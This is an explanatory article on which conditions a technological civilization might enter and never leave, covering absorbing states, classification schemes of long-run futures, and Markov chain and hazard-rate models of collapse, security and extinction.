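# End states of technological civilizations: which conditions could a civilization enter and never leave?

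## What it means for a civilization never to leave a state

An end state of a technological civilization is a condition that the civilization might enter and never leave. Writers in philosophy, futures studies, economics and astrobiology have proposed many, including extinction, collapse without recovery, a world government that nobody can remove, and a spread through the galaxy that nobody can reverse. To propose an end state is to claim that it would be permanent, which is separate from claiming that civilization is likely to reach it. Claims of permanence can be tested against a concept from probability theory, the absorbing state, which a system has zero probability of leaving once it has entered.

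In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Bostrom pointed out that the distant future is not always harder to predict than the near future: nobody may know where a traveller will be one hour into her journey, but her position after five hours is easy to predict if she will have arrived by then. Absorbing states, if there are any, would be destinations in this sense. They would also matter more the longer the future lasts. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study by the research organisation Forethought of whether institutions could endure for millions of years, gives a simple argument for this. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, then over a long enough time it should end up in one. The argument fails if the yearly chance shrinks towards zero fast enough. But as Forethought notes, a society for which all such states had become permanently improbable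 would already have stabilised in at least one respect.

### The vocabulary

A state is a description of a system that leaves out finer detail. A lake is in the state "frozen" however thick its ice is, and the spring thaw is a transition from that state to another. For a civilization, the states are deliberately coarse descriptions such as "collapsed" or "ruled by one power". The future of humanity includes what everyone will eat for breakfast next Thursday, as Bostrom observes, and we can discuss it only by ignoring nearly all such detail.

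A gambler who has lost all her money and cannot borrow more is in an absorbing state, one she can never leave, because she has nothing to bet. A closed set of states is one that a system can move within but never leave. For example, a chess bishop that starts on a white square can move among the 32 white squares but can never reach a black one.

A metastable state lasts very long compared with the changes inside it, but the system eventually leaves it. A ball in a shallow dip on a shelf stays there through thousands of small tremors, then rolls out when a heavy lorry passes. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. For a light bulb, it is the chance that a bulb still working this morning fails today. The hazard rate of leaving is zero for an absorbing state and small but above zero for a metastable one. Someone who saw the ball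 stay put for a week could not tell from that whether the dip was shallow or too deep to escape, so a long period of stability is weak evidence of permanence unless one also knows what holds the system in place.

In Bostrom's scenario of recurrent collapse, advanced societies fall, survivors rebuild, and the new societies fall in turn, indefinitely. No single state in the cycle is absorbing, but the cycle as a whole would be a closed set if a civilization could never leave it. Bostrom doubts that it is closed, because each round carries some chance of extinction or of breaking through to a much higher level of development. Unless that chance shrinks towards zero quickly enough, the cycle eventually ends with probability one, which would make recurrent collapse metastable.

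### The candidates

Extinction means the members of a civilization die out and leave no successors. In an irrecoverable collapse, people survive but never rebuild an advanced society. In permanent stagnation, technology stops developing but society otherwise carries on. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which may behave well or badly. Under stable totalitarianism, a regime would control its subjects so thoroughly that nobody could remove it. A benevolent world authority might hold as much power and use it to protect the people it governs.

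In a multipolar world, several independent powers compete or keep apart, with no authority above them. In withdrawal, a civilization turns away from the outside universe, into virtual worlds or a long dormancy. Machine successors would replace the biological species that built them. Expansion through space would spread settlements so far apart that almost no single disaster could reach them all.

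A civilization may be in several of these conditions at once, and may leave one while remaining in another. For example, a singleton could stagnate, and an expanding civilization could consist of machines.

### Usable energy and the meaning of "never"

Physics limits how long a civilization can stay in any state that has anyone alive in it. According to the cosmology paper *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*, a civilization that avoids natural catastrophe and self-destruction "will in the end run out of energy". This would take a very long time. *A Dying Universe* divides the future into eras by powers of ten in years. Ordinary stars supply most of the energy until about 10¹⁴ years. From then until about 10³⁷ years, most ordinary matter sits in brown dwarfs, white dwarfs and neutron stars, and the decay of protons releases a little energy. Black holes then evaporate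 until about 10¹⁰⁰ years, after which little remains except thin radiation and a few kinds of low-mass particle.

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for a creature to have infinite experience on finite energy, which Krauss and Starkman describe and reject in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. Dyson assumed that a creature at a lower temperature T would think more slowly, at a rate proportional to T, and would use energy at a rate proportional to T². Each moment of experience would therefore take less energy as the creature cooled. But the power that a cold body can radiate falls as T³, faster than the heat it produces, so the creature would eventually be unable to shed its waste heat. Dyson therefore proposed that it hibernate, waking for a shrinking fraction of the time and continuing to radiate while it sleeps. If its temperature falls with time t as t⁻ᵖ, and the waking fraction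 falls in proportion to the temperature, then its total energy use is finite and its total experience is infinite when p is greater than 1/3 and no greater than 1/2.

Whether the scheme could work depends partly on dark energy, the unexplained energy of empty space that speeds up cosmic expansion. If dark energy is a positive cosmological constant, meaning that its density never changes, space keeps a fixed minimum temperature. A creature cannot cool below that temperature without spending energy on refrigeration, so each moment of experience requires a minimum amount of energy, and a finite store can sustain only a finite number of moments. Krauss and Starkman go further and argue that life must end in any expanding universe, because a civilization can gather only finite energy, the alarm clocks that end each hibernation need power and must eventually fail, and a system with finite memory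 has to erase old data, which produces heat. Barrow and Hervik dispute this general claim in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*. They found that in some universes that expand at slightly different rates in different directions, information processing could continue forever on tidal energy from gravitational waves, but they agree that it dies out under a positive cosmological constant.

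Astronomers disagree about whether dark energy is constant. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes results suggesting that it is weakening. They come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a survey that is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans told Schilling that she was very convinced. The team puts the odds of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but the cosmologist George Efstathiou is even more certain that its interpretation is wrong. If dark energy faded to nothing, one of Barrow and Hervik's conditions would hold. The universe could also collapse. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, fitted a model with a negative cosmological constant to data from another project, the Dark Energy Survey, combined with other measurements. In their best fit, the expansion stops about 11 billion years from now and the universe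 collapses in about 20 billion. The data constrain the model only loosely, and Luu, Qiu and Tye say that the observations still need to be checked, so the date is best read as an illustration of how early the end could come.

On a strict reading, the absence of civilization is probably the only absorbing state, and every other candidate fails for the same reason. It is more useful to ask whether a state would last for a given period. A state is absorbing over a horizon if the probability of leaving it within that period is below a stated small number, such as 1 percent in a million years. A million years is five times the age Bostrom gives for the human species, but only 1/20,000 of the time before the collapse that Luu and colleagues calculate, so most of the argument need not depend on cosmology.

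The standard is still strict, because a state with a steady hazard rate meets it only if its chance of ending is at most about one in a hundred million per year. A regime with a one in a million chance of ending each year would have only a 0.1 percent chance of ending within a thousand years, and anyone living under it might reasonably call it eternal. Over a million years, its chance of ending would be about 63 percent. A claim that a state is absorbing should therefore include the time horizon, since this regime is absorbing over a thousand years but not over a million.

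"Probability" also needs a definition, because nobody has a record of civilizations to count. Forethought suggests imagining a far better informed observer who has watched millions of civilizations like ours, and asking what that observer would predict. We can still be unsure what the prediction would be. Being 50 percent confident that a regime is absorbing over a million years is therefore different from thinking the observer would give it a 50 percent chance of lasting that long.

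### How the description decides whether a state has ended

Suppose a dictator seizes a group of provinces and founds a ruling party. He dies in year 40 and his deputy takes over. In year 110 the party drops the founder's creed for one that attracts more recruits. In year 180 it loses the original provinces in a war but continues to rule from land it conquered in the meantime.

When a dictatorship ends, or whether it has ended, depends on how the state is described. "Rule by the founder" ends in year 40, "rule under the founder's creed" in year 110, and "rule over the original provinces" in year 180. "Rule by a party that its subjects cannot remove" has not ended, and someone who believes dictatorships are permanent could cite the entire history in support. All four descriptions are accurate, so the events alone don't determine which one to use.

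An extreme enough choice of description makes any claim of permanence trivially true or trivially false. No state of the world lasts a second if it is described in fine enough detail, and nothing can leave a state described only as "something exists". A claim that some condition would be absorbing is therefore meaningful only if its author fixes the description beforehand, and interesting only if the description picks out something that matters. Bostrom lists some features that he thinks matter by almost any standard, such as whether life from Earth dies out and whether it colonizes the galaxy, and allows that people can reasonably disagree about others. The dictatorship's subjects probably care more about whether they can get rid of their rulers than about the official creed. That is a reason to prefer the fourth description, although someone exiled from the lost provinces might care more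 about the territory.

Even for extinction, the description of the state determines which outcomes it includes. *Homo sapiens* could cease to exist by dying out or, as Bostrom notes, by developing into one or more different kinds of being. "No *Homo sapiens*" describes both outcomes, while "no intelligent life of earthly origin" describes only the first.

Institutions that try to keep their aims unchanged would face the difficulty themselves, because the world changes, old aims need fresh interpretation, and somebody has to decide which interpretations are faithful. Forethought argues that the answer depends on the aim, but offers some tests. One is to give copies of the original decision-makers a faithful summary of their successors' reasoning, and see whether the copies are confident that the successors have broken a rule the originals never wanted broken. The founder of the party might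 well conclude from the new creed that his regime was over, even though his successors would call the change reform.

### Irreversible events that leave the future open

A system can keep changing after it passes a point of no return. A broken egg cannot go back in its shell, for example, but it can still become an omelette or a cake. Irreversibility means that a system cannot return to its earlier state, whereas permanence means that it cannot leave its current one. In the vocabulary above, an irreversible event moves a system into a closed set of states that excludes its old state. The system has reached an absorbing state only if that set has a single member.

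Forethought describes a case in which many independent groups send out waves of colonists in different directions, until no authority can ever again coordinate them all. Forethought counts this as lock-in, its term for an event that greatly narrows the range of likely futures, because a united civilization is no longer among them. Yet each wave of colonists might build a different society, and those societies might change for billions of years. The civilization as a whole would remain divided forever, but we could infer almost nothing from that about life in any one settlement.

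A lasting condition can also arise without an identifiable point of no return. A government might secure itself for a few decades, use those decades to secure itself for a few centuries, and so on. Forethought argues that such a process could end in very high stability without any sharp moment at which the outcome became fixed. Opponents who waited for a decisive step would therefore never see one.

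A related mistake in forecasting is to confuse the probability that civilization will have reached a condition by a given date with the probability that it will be in that condition on that date. The first probability cannot fall as the date moves further off, whatever the condition. For extinction the two are the same because, as Bostrom puts it, "If humanity goes extinct, it stays extinct." They can differ for what he calls a posthuman condition, a level of technology or economy at which human life has changed radically, since a civilization might reach that level and later fall back. He adds that the yearly chance of falling back may decline over time, so a civilization might become less likely to leave the posthuman condition the longer it stayed there.

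### Permanence and value

Whether a civilization can leave a state is a descriptive question, independent of the evaluative question of whether the state is good. Bostrom's concept of an existential catastrophe combines the two. Such an event must either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or drastically and permanently curtail its potential for desirable development. In his example, a global tyranny would qualify if it were sufficiently horrible and nobody could ever overthrow it.

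A terrible state can be temporary. Bostrom considers a pandemic that kills at least 95 percent of humanity while some groups survive in quarantine. This would be worse than anything in recorded history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants rebuilt. He also allows that the end of *Homo sapiens* might not be a disaster if new forms of intelligent life had by then taken up and extended what was valuable in humanity.

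Good states can be absorbing too, and there are reasons to want some of them to be. Forethought says people might want to secure basic human rights for a very long time, and argues that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever becoming permanent. It describes a plausibly good arrangement that would resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Such a society might keep its main features for a million years because its members, though free to change them, continued to prefer them. If permanence is defined by how likely a state is to last, this society would be as absorbing as a tyranny that crushed every revolt. Forethought acknowledges this as a drawback of the definition, because it cannot distinguish a rash decision that binds everyone afterwards from the settled view of people who remain willing to change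 their minds.

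## The main classifications of long-run futures

Several writers have sorted the possible futures of civilization into a few types. Some wanted to rank dangers, others to found a field of study or to help astronomers decide what to look for, and most were not trying to identify end states. The same condition can therefore fall under different headings in different schemes, or under none.

### Levels of development

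The simplest scheme uses a single scale, the level of technological development. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom describes four families of futures: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He draws them as lines on a graph of technological development over time, where a horizontal band marks the levels he calls the human condition. Recurrent collapse rises and falls within the band, a plateau stays level within it, posthumanity rises above it, and extinction falls below it.

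He defines the posthuman condition broadly. A society qualifies if it meets any one of six conditions: its population exceeds a trillion; life expectancy exceeds 500 years; a large share of its members have cognitive abilities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum; most people have nearly complete control over their sensory input; psychological suffering has become rare; or some equally profound change has happened.

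Bostrom then redraws the graph on a larger scale, where the human condition is a thin strip among all the possible levels of development and a line that stays inside the strip forever looks peculiar. He concludes that the longer the period we consider, the less likely civilization is to remain in the human condition throughout.

The strip's narrowness does not by itself show that civilization will leave it. A thermostat can hold a room within one degree for years while the temperature outside varies by forty. Bostrom's argument also requires development to continue, and he gives a reason to expect this in his technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological effort never effectively ceases, civilization will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He thinks physics allows a posthuman condition, so only an end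 to the effort, or a disaster, would keep civilization from rising above the strip.

Bostrom accepts that technological development might stop. He considers a plateau more likely to last than recurrent collapse because a plateau is compatible with complete stasis, for example under a very stable political system that uses surveillance and population control to preserve itself. His argument against a plateau is therefore strong if people keep inventing things but much weaker if someone enforces the plateau.

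The cumulative probability of extinction can never fall, but it need not approach certainty. Bostrom lists reasons why the risk per century might fall steeply after the next few centuries: machines far more intelligent than humans might guide civilization, settlements might be spread over several solar systems, and the most dangerous inventions might already have been made. If the risk were 10 percent in the first century and halved in every century after that, the total would never exceed 20 percent.

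### Ways of losing a good future

Other schemes classify only the futures that go wrong. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) divides existential catastrophes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is sudden extinction, accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. A shriek produces a posthuman society that realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything worth having.

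Bostrom revised the list in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), using technological maturity as the reference point. A civilization is technologically mature when its productivity and its control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Humanity might go extinct before maturity, or survive without ever reaching it. Bostrom calls the second outcome permanent stagnation, which includes collapse without recovery, a plateau and an endless cycle of collapses. Humanity might also reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them.

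In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He divides such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, and sorts dystopias by who wants them. In the first kind, nobody wants the world they live in, but people cannot coordinate a way out. In the second, a small group imposes its wishes on everyone else. In the third, most people want a world that falls far short of what they could have had.

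Bostrom and Ord both include permanence in their definitions, so their lists resemble lists of absorbing states. Defining a category this way doesn't show that anything belongs in it, so anyone who calls a particular regime an unrecoverable dystopia still has to explain why nobody could ever recover from it. Both lists deliberately omit good end states because they are meant to identify what to avoid.

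### Whole paths and combinations of features

*Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) classifies the entire path that civilization takes for as long as it could exist. On a status quo trajectory, civilization stays broadly as it is into the distant future. Catastrophe trajectories include at least one event that significantly harms it. Technological transformation trajectories follow from radical breakthroughs, and astronomical trajectories take civilization beyond its home planet into the accessible parts of the cosmos. Baum and colleagues judge the status quo unlikely to persist, especially given long-term astronomical processes. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion from the pace of technological change, so one argument could fail without the other failing.

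A classification can also start from separate features and combine them. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) imagined Earth a thousand years from now to get examples of how a technological planet might look from a distance. They used general morphological analysis, a method that lists the possible values of several features, forms every combination, and discards the self-contradictory ones.

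One classification uses eight features. Three describe society: whether the economy's resources are scarce or plentiful, who rules (one person, a few, everyone or nobody), and whether social organisation is hierarchical or distributed. These give 16 combinations. The other five describe technology, including where it is located, whether anyone planned it, and how far it overlaps with the living world. These give 360 combinations, and multiplying the two sets gives a total of 5,760.

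The team scored each pair of values for consistency from 0 to 3 and rejected the low-scoring pairs. For example, rule by one person did not fit with a distributed society. Three social combinations and eleven technological ones remained. The team then matched social combinations with technological ones, based on whether the beliefs underlying each society suited the technology, and merged similar cases until ten scenarios remained. The language model Claude drafted arguments for and against the pairings, but it made some errors, and the researchers made the final judgements themselves. They say other investigators could build up the details using the same steps and arrive at different worlds.

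In five of the ten scenarios, population and energy use have stopped growing. Two of these follow a collapse. People live by simple tools and crafts in one and use simple technologies to repair a damaged planet in the other. The remaining three have abundance. One also has modest space settlements, another has a re-engineered Earth and Mars, and in the third, some people restore Earth while others leave it. Growth continues in four scenarios, which describe an autocracy, a scramble for scarce resources, a fragile civilization that regulates most biological processes, and a society of sentient machines that has left Earth to its human inhabitants. In the last scenario, an oligarchy repeatedly rises and collapses.

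The table below compares the schemes. Its final column lists candidates from the previous section that have no category of their own, although some could fit inside a broader one.

| Scheme | Categories | Basis for sorting | Value judgement needed? | No category of its own for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, four families | Extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau, posthumanity | Level of development over time | No | Singletons, competition, withdrawal |
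| Bostrom, catastrophes (2002) | Bangs, crunches, shrieks, whimpers | How civilization loses its posthuman potential | Yes | Good end states, withdrawal |
| Bostrom, catastrophes (2013) | Extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation, subsequent ruination | Whether and how civilization reaches technological maturity | Yes | Good end states, competition, withdrawal |
| Ord | Extinction, unrecoverable collapse, unrecoverable dystopia | What remains once potential is gone | Yes | Good end states, withdrawal |
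| Baum and colleagues | Status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation, astronomical | The main change along the whole path | Partly, for "harm" | Singletons, competition, withdrawal |
| Haqq-Misra and colleagues | Ten scenarios | Economy, politics, society and technology | No | Extinction, virtual worlds, dormancy |

### States, paths, causes and values

Each of Baum and colleagues' four trajectories describes a civilization's whole future, which is not a state that the civilization can enter or leave. A trajectory can therefore be called absorbing only if it leads to a condition that the civilization never leaves. The trajectories also overlap. For example, a civilization that suffers a nuclear war, rebuilds, creates artificial minds and settles other stars has followed three of the four.

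Haqq-Misra and colleagues suggest that up to nine of the ten scenarios could persist for much longer than a thousand years. Four of the ten are still growing, so at least three of those nine must be too, and growth cannot continue forever. The autocracy grows the slowest of the four, at 0.12 percent a year, yet in about 25,000 years it would use more energy than the Sun's entire output. Autocratic rule might outlast the growth, which is a reason to assess the two separately.

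Some categories mix causes with outcomes. Baum and colleagues' definition of a catastrophe trajectory requires only an event that causes significant harm, but the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum directed, summarised the category as futures in which civilization collapses. A war that killed a tenth of humanity and did damage that survivors repaired within a century would meet the definition but not the summary. Bostrom's bangs include deaths from many causes, such as nuclear war and engineered disease. Anyone trying to prevent extinction needs to distinguish these causes, but the causes don't affect whether an extinct species stays extinct.

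Value judgements also make classification difficult, because two people can agree on every fact about a society and still classify it differently. Suppose everyone lives contentedly in virtual worlds and nobody ever leaves the solar system. One observer might call this a dystopia that its inhabitants mistakenly want, and another might call it a success. Bostrom largely avoids this problem in his four families. He prefers "technological development" to "progress" because "progress" implies that things are getting better.

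These distinctions affect which conditions count as end states. In *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, the forum writer Arepo asks how much value a disaster short of extinction would destroy. The model has seven conditions: extinction, a struggle for survival, preindustrial society, industrial society, a time of perils in which people could wreck civilization but have no secure colonies, a multiplanetary civilization, and an interstellar one. Arepo does not list permanent stagnation and unrecoverable dystopia separately, but treats them as ways of failing to become interstellar.

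Arepo defines extinction to include any failure to escape Earth before the Sun destroys it. A stagnant society that lasted for hundreds of millions of years would therefore fall into the same category as one that died in a pandemic next year. This grouping makes sense if nearly all the value of the future lies in settling other galaxies, because every society that never leaves the solar system has then lost nearly all of that value, and the differences between such societies matter little. It is also defensible over a long enough horizon, because no society can stay on Earth forever.

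Over a million years, however, the Sun imposes no such deadline, and stagnation might be absorbing. Arepo's model has no separate state for this. Arepo acknowledges that a long-lasting global totalitarian government could make the picture very different, and that the model can include one only by averaging its effects into the probabilities of moving between other conditions. That averaging hides how likely people under such a government are to escape it.

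A tyranny could also settle other stars and continue to police its people there. In Arepo's model, it would then have reached the interstellar condition, which Arepo treats as equivalent to lasting security. Ord would classify the same society as an unrecoverable dystopia if nobody could ever overthrow it. Both classifications are correct because Arepo classifies civilizations by how far they have spread, while Ord considers what has become of their potential.

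### Competition and withdrawal

Classifying futures by technological development does not specify who holds power. Bostrom points out that liberal democracy could be the final form of government, as the political theorist Francis Fukuyama proposed, even if humanity does not remain in the human condition. Either a singleton or a group of rival powers could hold power in a civilization that has plateaued or in a posthuman one.

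The distribution of power might nonetheless determine whether a level of development lasts. In a shorter article also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom observes that when a country stagnated in the past, rivals that kept developing could eventually invade it or force it to reform. A singleton would have no outside rivals, and new surveillance technology might protect it from revolt, so its stagnation could continue.

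The same article describes a competitive future that belongs to the same family as a comfortable one. Human minds copied onto computers could copy themselves, and unless something restricted their reproduction, they could quickly reach a Malthusian equilibrium, in which income barely covers the cost of staying in existence. Such a society would count as posthuman if it had more than a trillion members, but so would a society of a billion people who each lived in luxury for 600 years.

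Some schemes include competition, usually as a misfortune. Bostrom's whimpers include the gradual erosion of human values by evolutionary competition, and Ord's dystopias include worlds that nobody wants but people cannot coordinate to change. The scramble for resources, one of the ten scenarios, comes closer to describing competition itself, but its population is still growing, so it has not reached an equilibrium. Haqq-Misra and colleagues rejected every combination in which nobody rules as inconsistent with the other features. None of the schemes has a category for independent powers that remain divided forever and live tolerably well.

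The ten scenarios are also limited by their assumptions. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis, 2025), a sequel about telescopes, states that humans have survived and stayed in the solar system in all ten. The scenario with sentient machines therefore shows machines expanding alongside humans, and cannot show what would follow if machines replaced humans.

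None of the schemes has a category for withdrawal. Bostrom would class a retreat into virtual worlds as posthumanity, since people there could control nearly everything they sensed, but he would class a civilization colonizing the galaxy the same way. The closest of the ten scenarios are the one in which rituals and oral traditions discourage technology, and the one in which opponents of technology restore Earth while its supporters spread through space. In both, people turn away from machines, whereas a civilization that withdrew into virtual worlds would depend on them completely. A long dormancy is even harder to classify, because a civilization that shut itself down for a billion years and left working machinery to wake it would have a very high level of development if judged by its abilities, but one close to zero if judged by its activity.

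## Markov chain and hazard-rate models

Given the right probabilities, a Markov chain shows how likely a civilization is to move from one condition to another and how long it would stay in each, which a classification of possible futures does not. The chain consists of a set of states and a table that lists, for each state, the probability of being in every state one step later. Its defining assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state, regardless of how or when the system reached it.

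### A chain with four states

Suppose civilization begins in a time of perils. From there it might gain lasting security, collapse or go extinct. The table gives the probability of each move per century, using invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

| From | To perils | To collapsed | To secure | To extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perils | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Collapsed | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.01 |
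| Secure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Extinct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1. "Secure" and "extinct" are absorbing, because a civilization in either state is certain to still be in that state a century later.

Let *a* be the probability that a civilization in perils eventually becomes secure, and *b* the same probability for a collapsed one. In the next century, a civilization in perils has a 0.90 chance of staying there, which leaves its probability of eventual security at *a*. It has a 0.05 chance of collapsing, which changes that probability to *b*, and a 0.03 chance of becoming secure. So a = 0.90a + 0.05b + 0.03. Similarly, b = 0.90b + 0.09a, which simplifies to b = 0.9a. Substituting this into the first equation gives a = 0.3/0.55, or about 55 percent, and b is about 49 percent. The remaining probability in each case is the chance of eventual extinction.

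Collapse lowers this civilization's chance of reaching security by only six percentage points because it usually gets another attempt. If we leave out the centuries in which nothing changes, a period of perils ends in security 30 percent of the time, in extinction 20 percent and in collapse 50 percent. Nine out of ten collapsed civilizations recover, so the chance of collapsing and returning to perils is 45 percent.

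The expected time to absorption comes from similar equations, with one century added for each step. It is about 27 centuries from perils and 35 from collapse. Doubling every probability of moving would halve these times but leave the 55 percent unchanged, because where a civilization ends up depends only on the relative sizes of the probabilities.

### A small leak

If a secure civilization instead has a 0.0001 chance per century of falling back into the perils state, extinction becomes the only absorbing state. A civilization can reach extinction from every other state, so it is certain to go extinct eventually, and its chance of permanent security drops from 55 percent to zero.

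Even so, a secure civilization would last about 2.2 million years on average. Each spell of security lasts a million years on average, and a civilization that loses its security has a 55 percent chance of regaining it, so a secure civilization can expect about 2.2 spells in total. Over shorter periods, the possibility of losing security has little effect. A civilization that starts in the perils state has about a 52 percent chance of being secure 100,000 years later, compared with 55 percent if security were permanent.

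A Markov chain cannot establish that a state is absorbing, because the modeller assumes this by setting the probability of leaving the state to zero. The chain only calculates what follows from that assumption. Observing a secure civilization for ten thousand years would not settle the question either. If its probability of leaving the secure state were 0.0001 per century, there would be a 99 percent chance of seeing no exit in that time.

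If a vast number of civilizations follow the leaky chain, the proportions among those not yet extinct eventually settle at about 99.7 percent secure, 0.2 percent in perils and 0.1 percent collapsed, whatever states they started in. Mathematicians who study metastability call these proportions a quasi-stationary distribution. Once the survivors reach it, they continue to go extinct at a constant rate of about 1 in 22,000 per century.

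The proportions take on the order of 30 centuries to settle, and the average survivor then lasts about 22,000 centuries, so the three surviving states are metastable as a group. Similarly, if the ball in a shallow dip rattles around so often before escaping that its starting position stops mattering, its chance of escaping is then the same every day.

This is a reason to expect a roughly constant hazard rate even from a condition with many internal states, as long as the system moves among those states much faster than it leaves the condition. A regime might qualify if its factions rise and fall every generation but it has only a one in ten thousand chance of falling each year. A regime that is slowly exhausting its soil would not, because its chance of falling rises over time.

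### When survival forever is possible

Many hazards change over time. If h(t) is the hazard rate of leaving a state at time t, the probability of still being in the state at that time is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

The integral adds up the hazard from the beginning until time t. This total can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. A total of 1 leaves a 37 percent chance of survival, and a total of 2 leaves about 14 percent. The probability of surviving forever is therefore greater than zero only if the total hazard over all time is finite.

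The next table compares three hazards that start at 2 percent per century. One stays constant. Another equals 1/(50 + t), where t is in centuries, and approaches 1/t as t grows. The third falls exponentially, as 0.02 exp(−t/50). The two falling hazards initially decline at the same rate.

| Time survived | Constant hazard | Falling as 1/t | Falling exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 82% | 83% | 83% |
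| 10,000 years | 14% | 33% | 42% |
| 100,000 years | 2 in a billion | 5% | 37% |
| 1 million years | effectively zero | 0.5% | 37% |
| Forever | 0 | 0 | 37% |

In the middle case, the hazard after a million years is only about one in a million per year and still falling. The civilization still ends with probability one, because the total hazard grows without limit, although ever more slowly. In the exponential case, the total hazard never exceeds 1. A risk that falls towards zero therefore allows permanence only if it falls fast enough. After a thousand years, the two falling hazards give almost identical chances of survival, so a long record would do little to distinguish them.

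The requirement is weaker over a finite horizon. To count as absorbing over a million years by the 1 percent standard, a state must have a total hazard of no more than about 0.01 over that period, whatever happens afterwards.

### Continuous time and Ord's estimates

A continuous-time Markov chain uses rates instead of probabilities per century, so a civilization can change state at any moment and the rates can vary with the date. Actuaries use such chains to model how patients move between health, sickness and death. A forum writer with actuarial training built one from Ord's estimates, in *The Precipice*, of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Those estimates include 1 in 10 for artificial intelligence whose aims conflict with ours, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

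These estimates give each risk's total for the century but not its timing, so the model has to assume how each risk changes over time. It assumes that nuclear risk peaks within a few decades and that climate risk doubles every ten years. Ord's totals for the two risks are equal, but in the model nuclear war has a 0.095 percent chance of being the catastrophe that happens, and climate change has a 0.088 percent chance. The climate figure is lower because more of the climate risk comes late in the century, when something else may already have ended civilization.

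The expected time until catastrophe is 194 years. About 100 of those years come from the period after the first century, for which Ord gave no estimates. The model assumes that the risk from artificial intelligence then stays at its final level, about 0.7 percent a year. If that risk vanished instead, which would also fit Ord's estimates, the expected time would be about 1,000 years.

### Repeated collapse

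In the worked chain, a civilization that has collapsed ten times has the same prospects as one that has never collapsed. The cyclical model in *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* also keeps the probabilities of moving between technological levels the same however often civilization falls back. Arepo (2023), in *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, relaxed this assumption slightly by separating our current time of perils from all later ones. Later civilizations would have to survive their own equivalents of the Cuban missile crisis with almost no fossil fuels, but they could learn from at least one earlier disaster. Arepo also dropped the state in which survivors struggle to stay alive, having concluded that humanity would almost certainly get through it.

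The decay model includes the number of collapses because each new civilization uses the most accessible resources, so its successors may find it harder to industrialize or to reach other planets. Arepo originally suggested that the first civilization after ours would probably still have coal, but that later ones would probably find fossil fuels uneconomic, and that phosphorus reserves might run out around the second or third. Greater caution about dangerous technology might improve the odds for a while.

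If the chance of recovering from a collapse in the worked chain is 90 percent the first time and halves with each further collapse, the chance of eventually becoming secure falls from 55 to 47 percent for a civilization in perils, and from 49 to 34 percent for one that has just collapsed for the first time. A first collapse then lowers that chance by about 13 percentage points instead of six. The chance of recovering from the first collapse has not changed, so the difference comes entirely from the lower chance of recovering from later ones.

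Arepo draws practical conclusions from the rate of decay. If decay is fast, the number of remaining attempts limits humanity's future, and saving resources for later civilizations may do more good than helping the next one recover quickly. A nuclear war that destroys resources would then be worse than a pandemic that leaves them intact. If decay is slow but each attempt is unlikely to succeed, humanity might need hundreds of attempts, and a lasting pollutant that reduced each attempt's chance of success by a few tenths of a percent could do serious damage overall.

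The perils-focused model also tracks progress within a time of perils, measured in years of uninterrupted technological development. Minor setbacks undo a few years of progress and so prolong civilization's exposure to danger. In Arepo's example, the risk of a major collapse is 0.2 percent a year, so a depression that erased ten years of progress would reduce the chance of becoming multiplanetary before such a collapse by about 2 percent. If a collapse would lower the chance of eventual success by 20 percent, the depression would reduce the expected value of the long-term future by about 0.4 percent.

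Arepo equates the interstellar condition with lasting security, so in all three models it is the only absorbing state besides extinction. Arepo acknowledges that a gamma-ray burst or a hostile artificial intelligence could in principle end an interstellar civilization, but accepts the simplification. Some other transitions that the models rule out matter less. Allowing a direct fall from industrial to preindustrial technology, for example, would not change which states are absorbing.

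### Whether the risk will fall steeply

Many people who believe that humanity faces a high risk of extinction also think it could have a very long future. Both beliefs can be correct only if the risk falls. Under the time of perils hypothesis, risk stays high for several centuries and then drops to a low level if humanity survives. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this hypothesis lacks good support.

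He mainly examines the value of reducing risk, starting from a model in which every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. This equals the value of only four centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 percent. Eliminating this century's risk would add only v, because civilization would face the same risk again in the next century. Even cutting the risk by 90 percent in every century would add only 45v if the initial risk were 20 percent.

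Even if later centuries are worth more, reducing this century's risk adds relatively little value when risk stays high. If the Nth century from now is worth N² times as much as this one and the risk is 20 percent in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, would be worth less than five times the current century. If the risk is 0.2 percent in every century, the same proportional cut would be worth almost 50,000 times the current century. A higher estimate of risk therefore lowers the estimated value of reducing it, unless the risk is also expected to fall.

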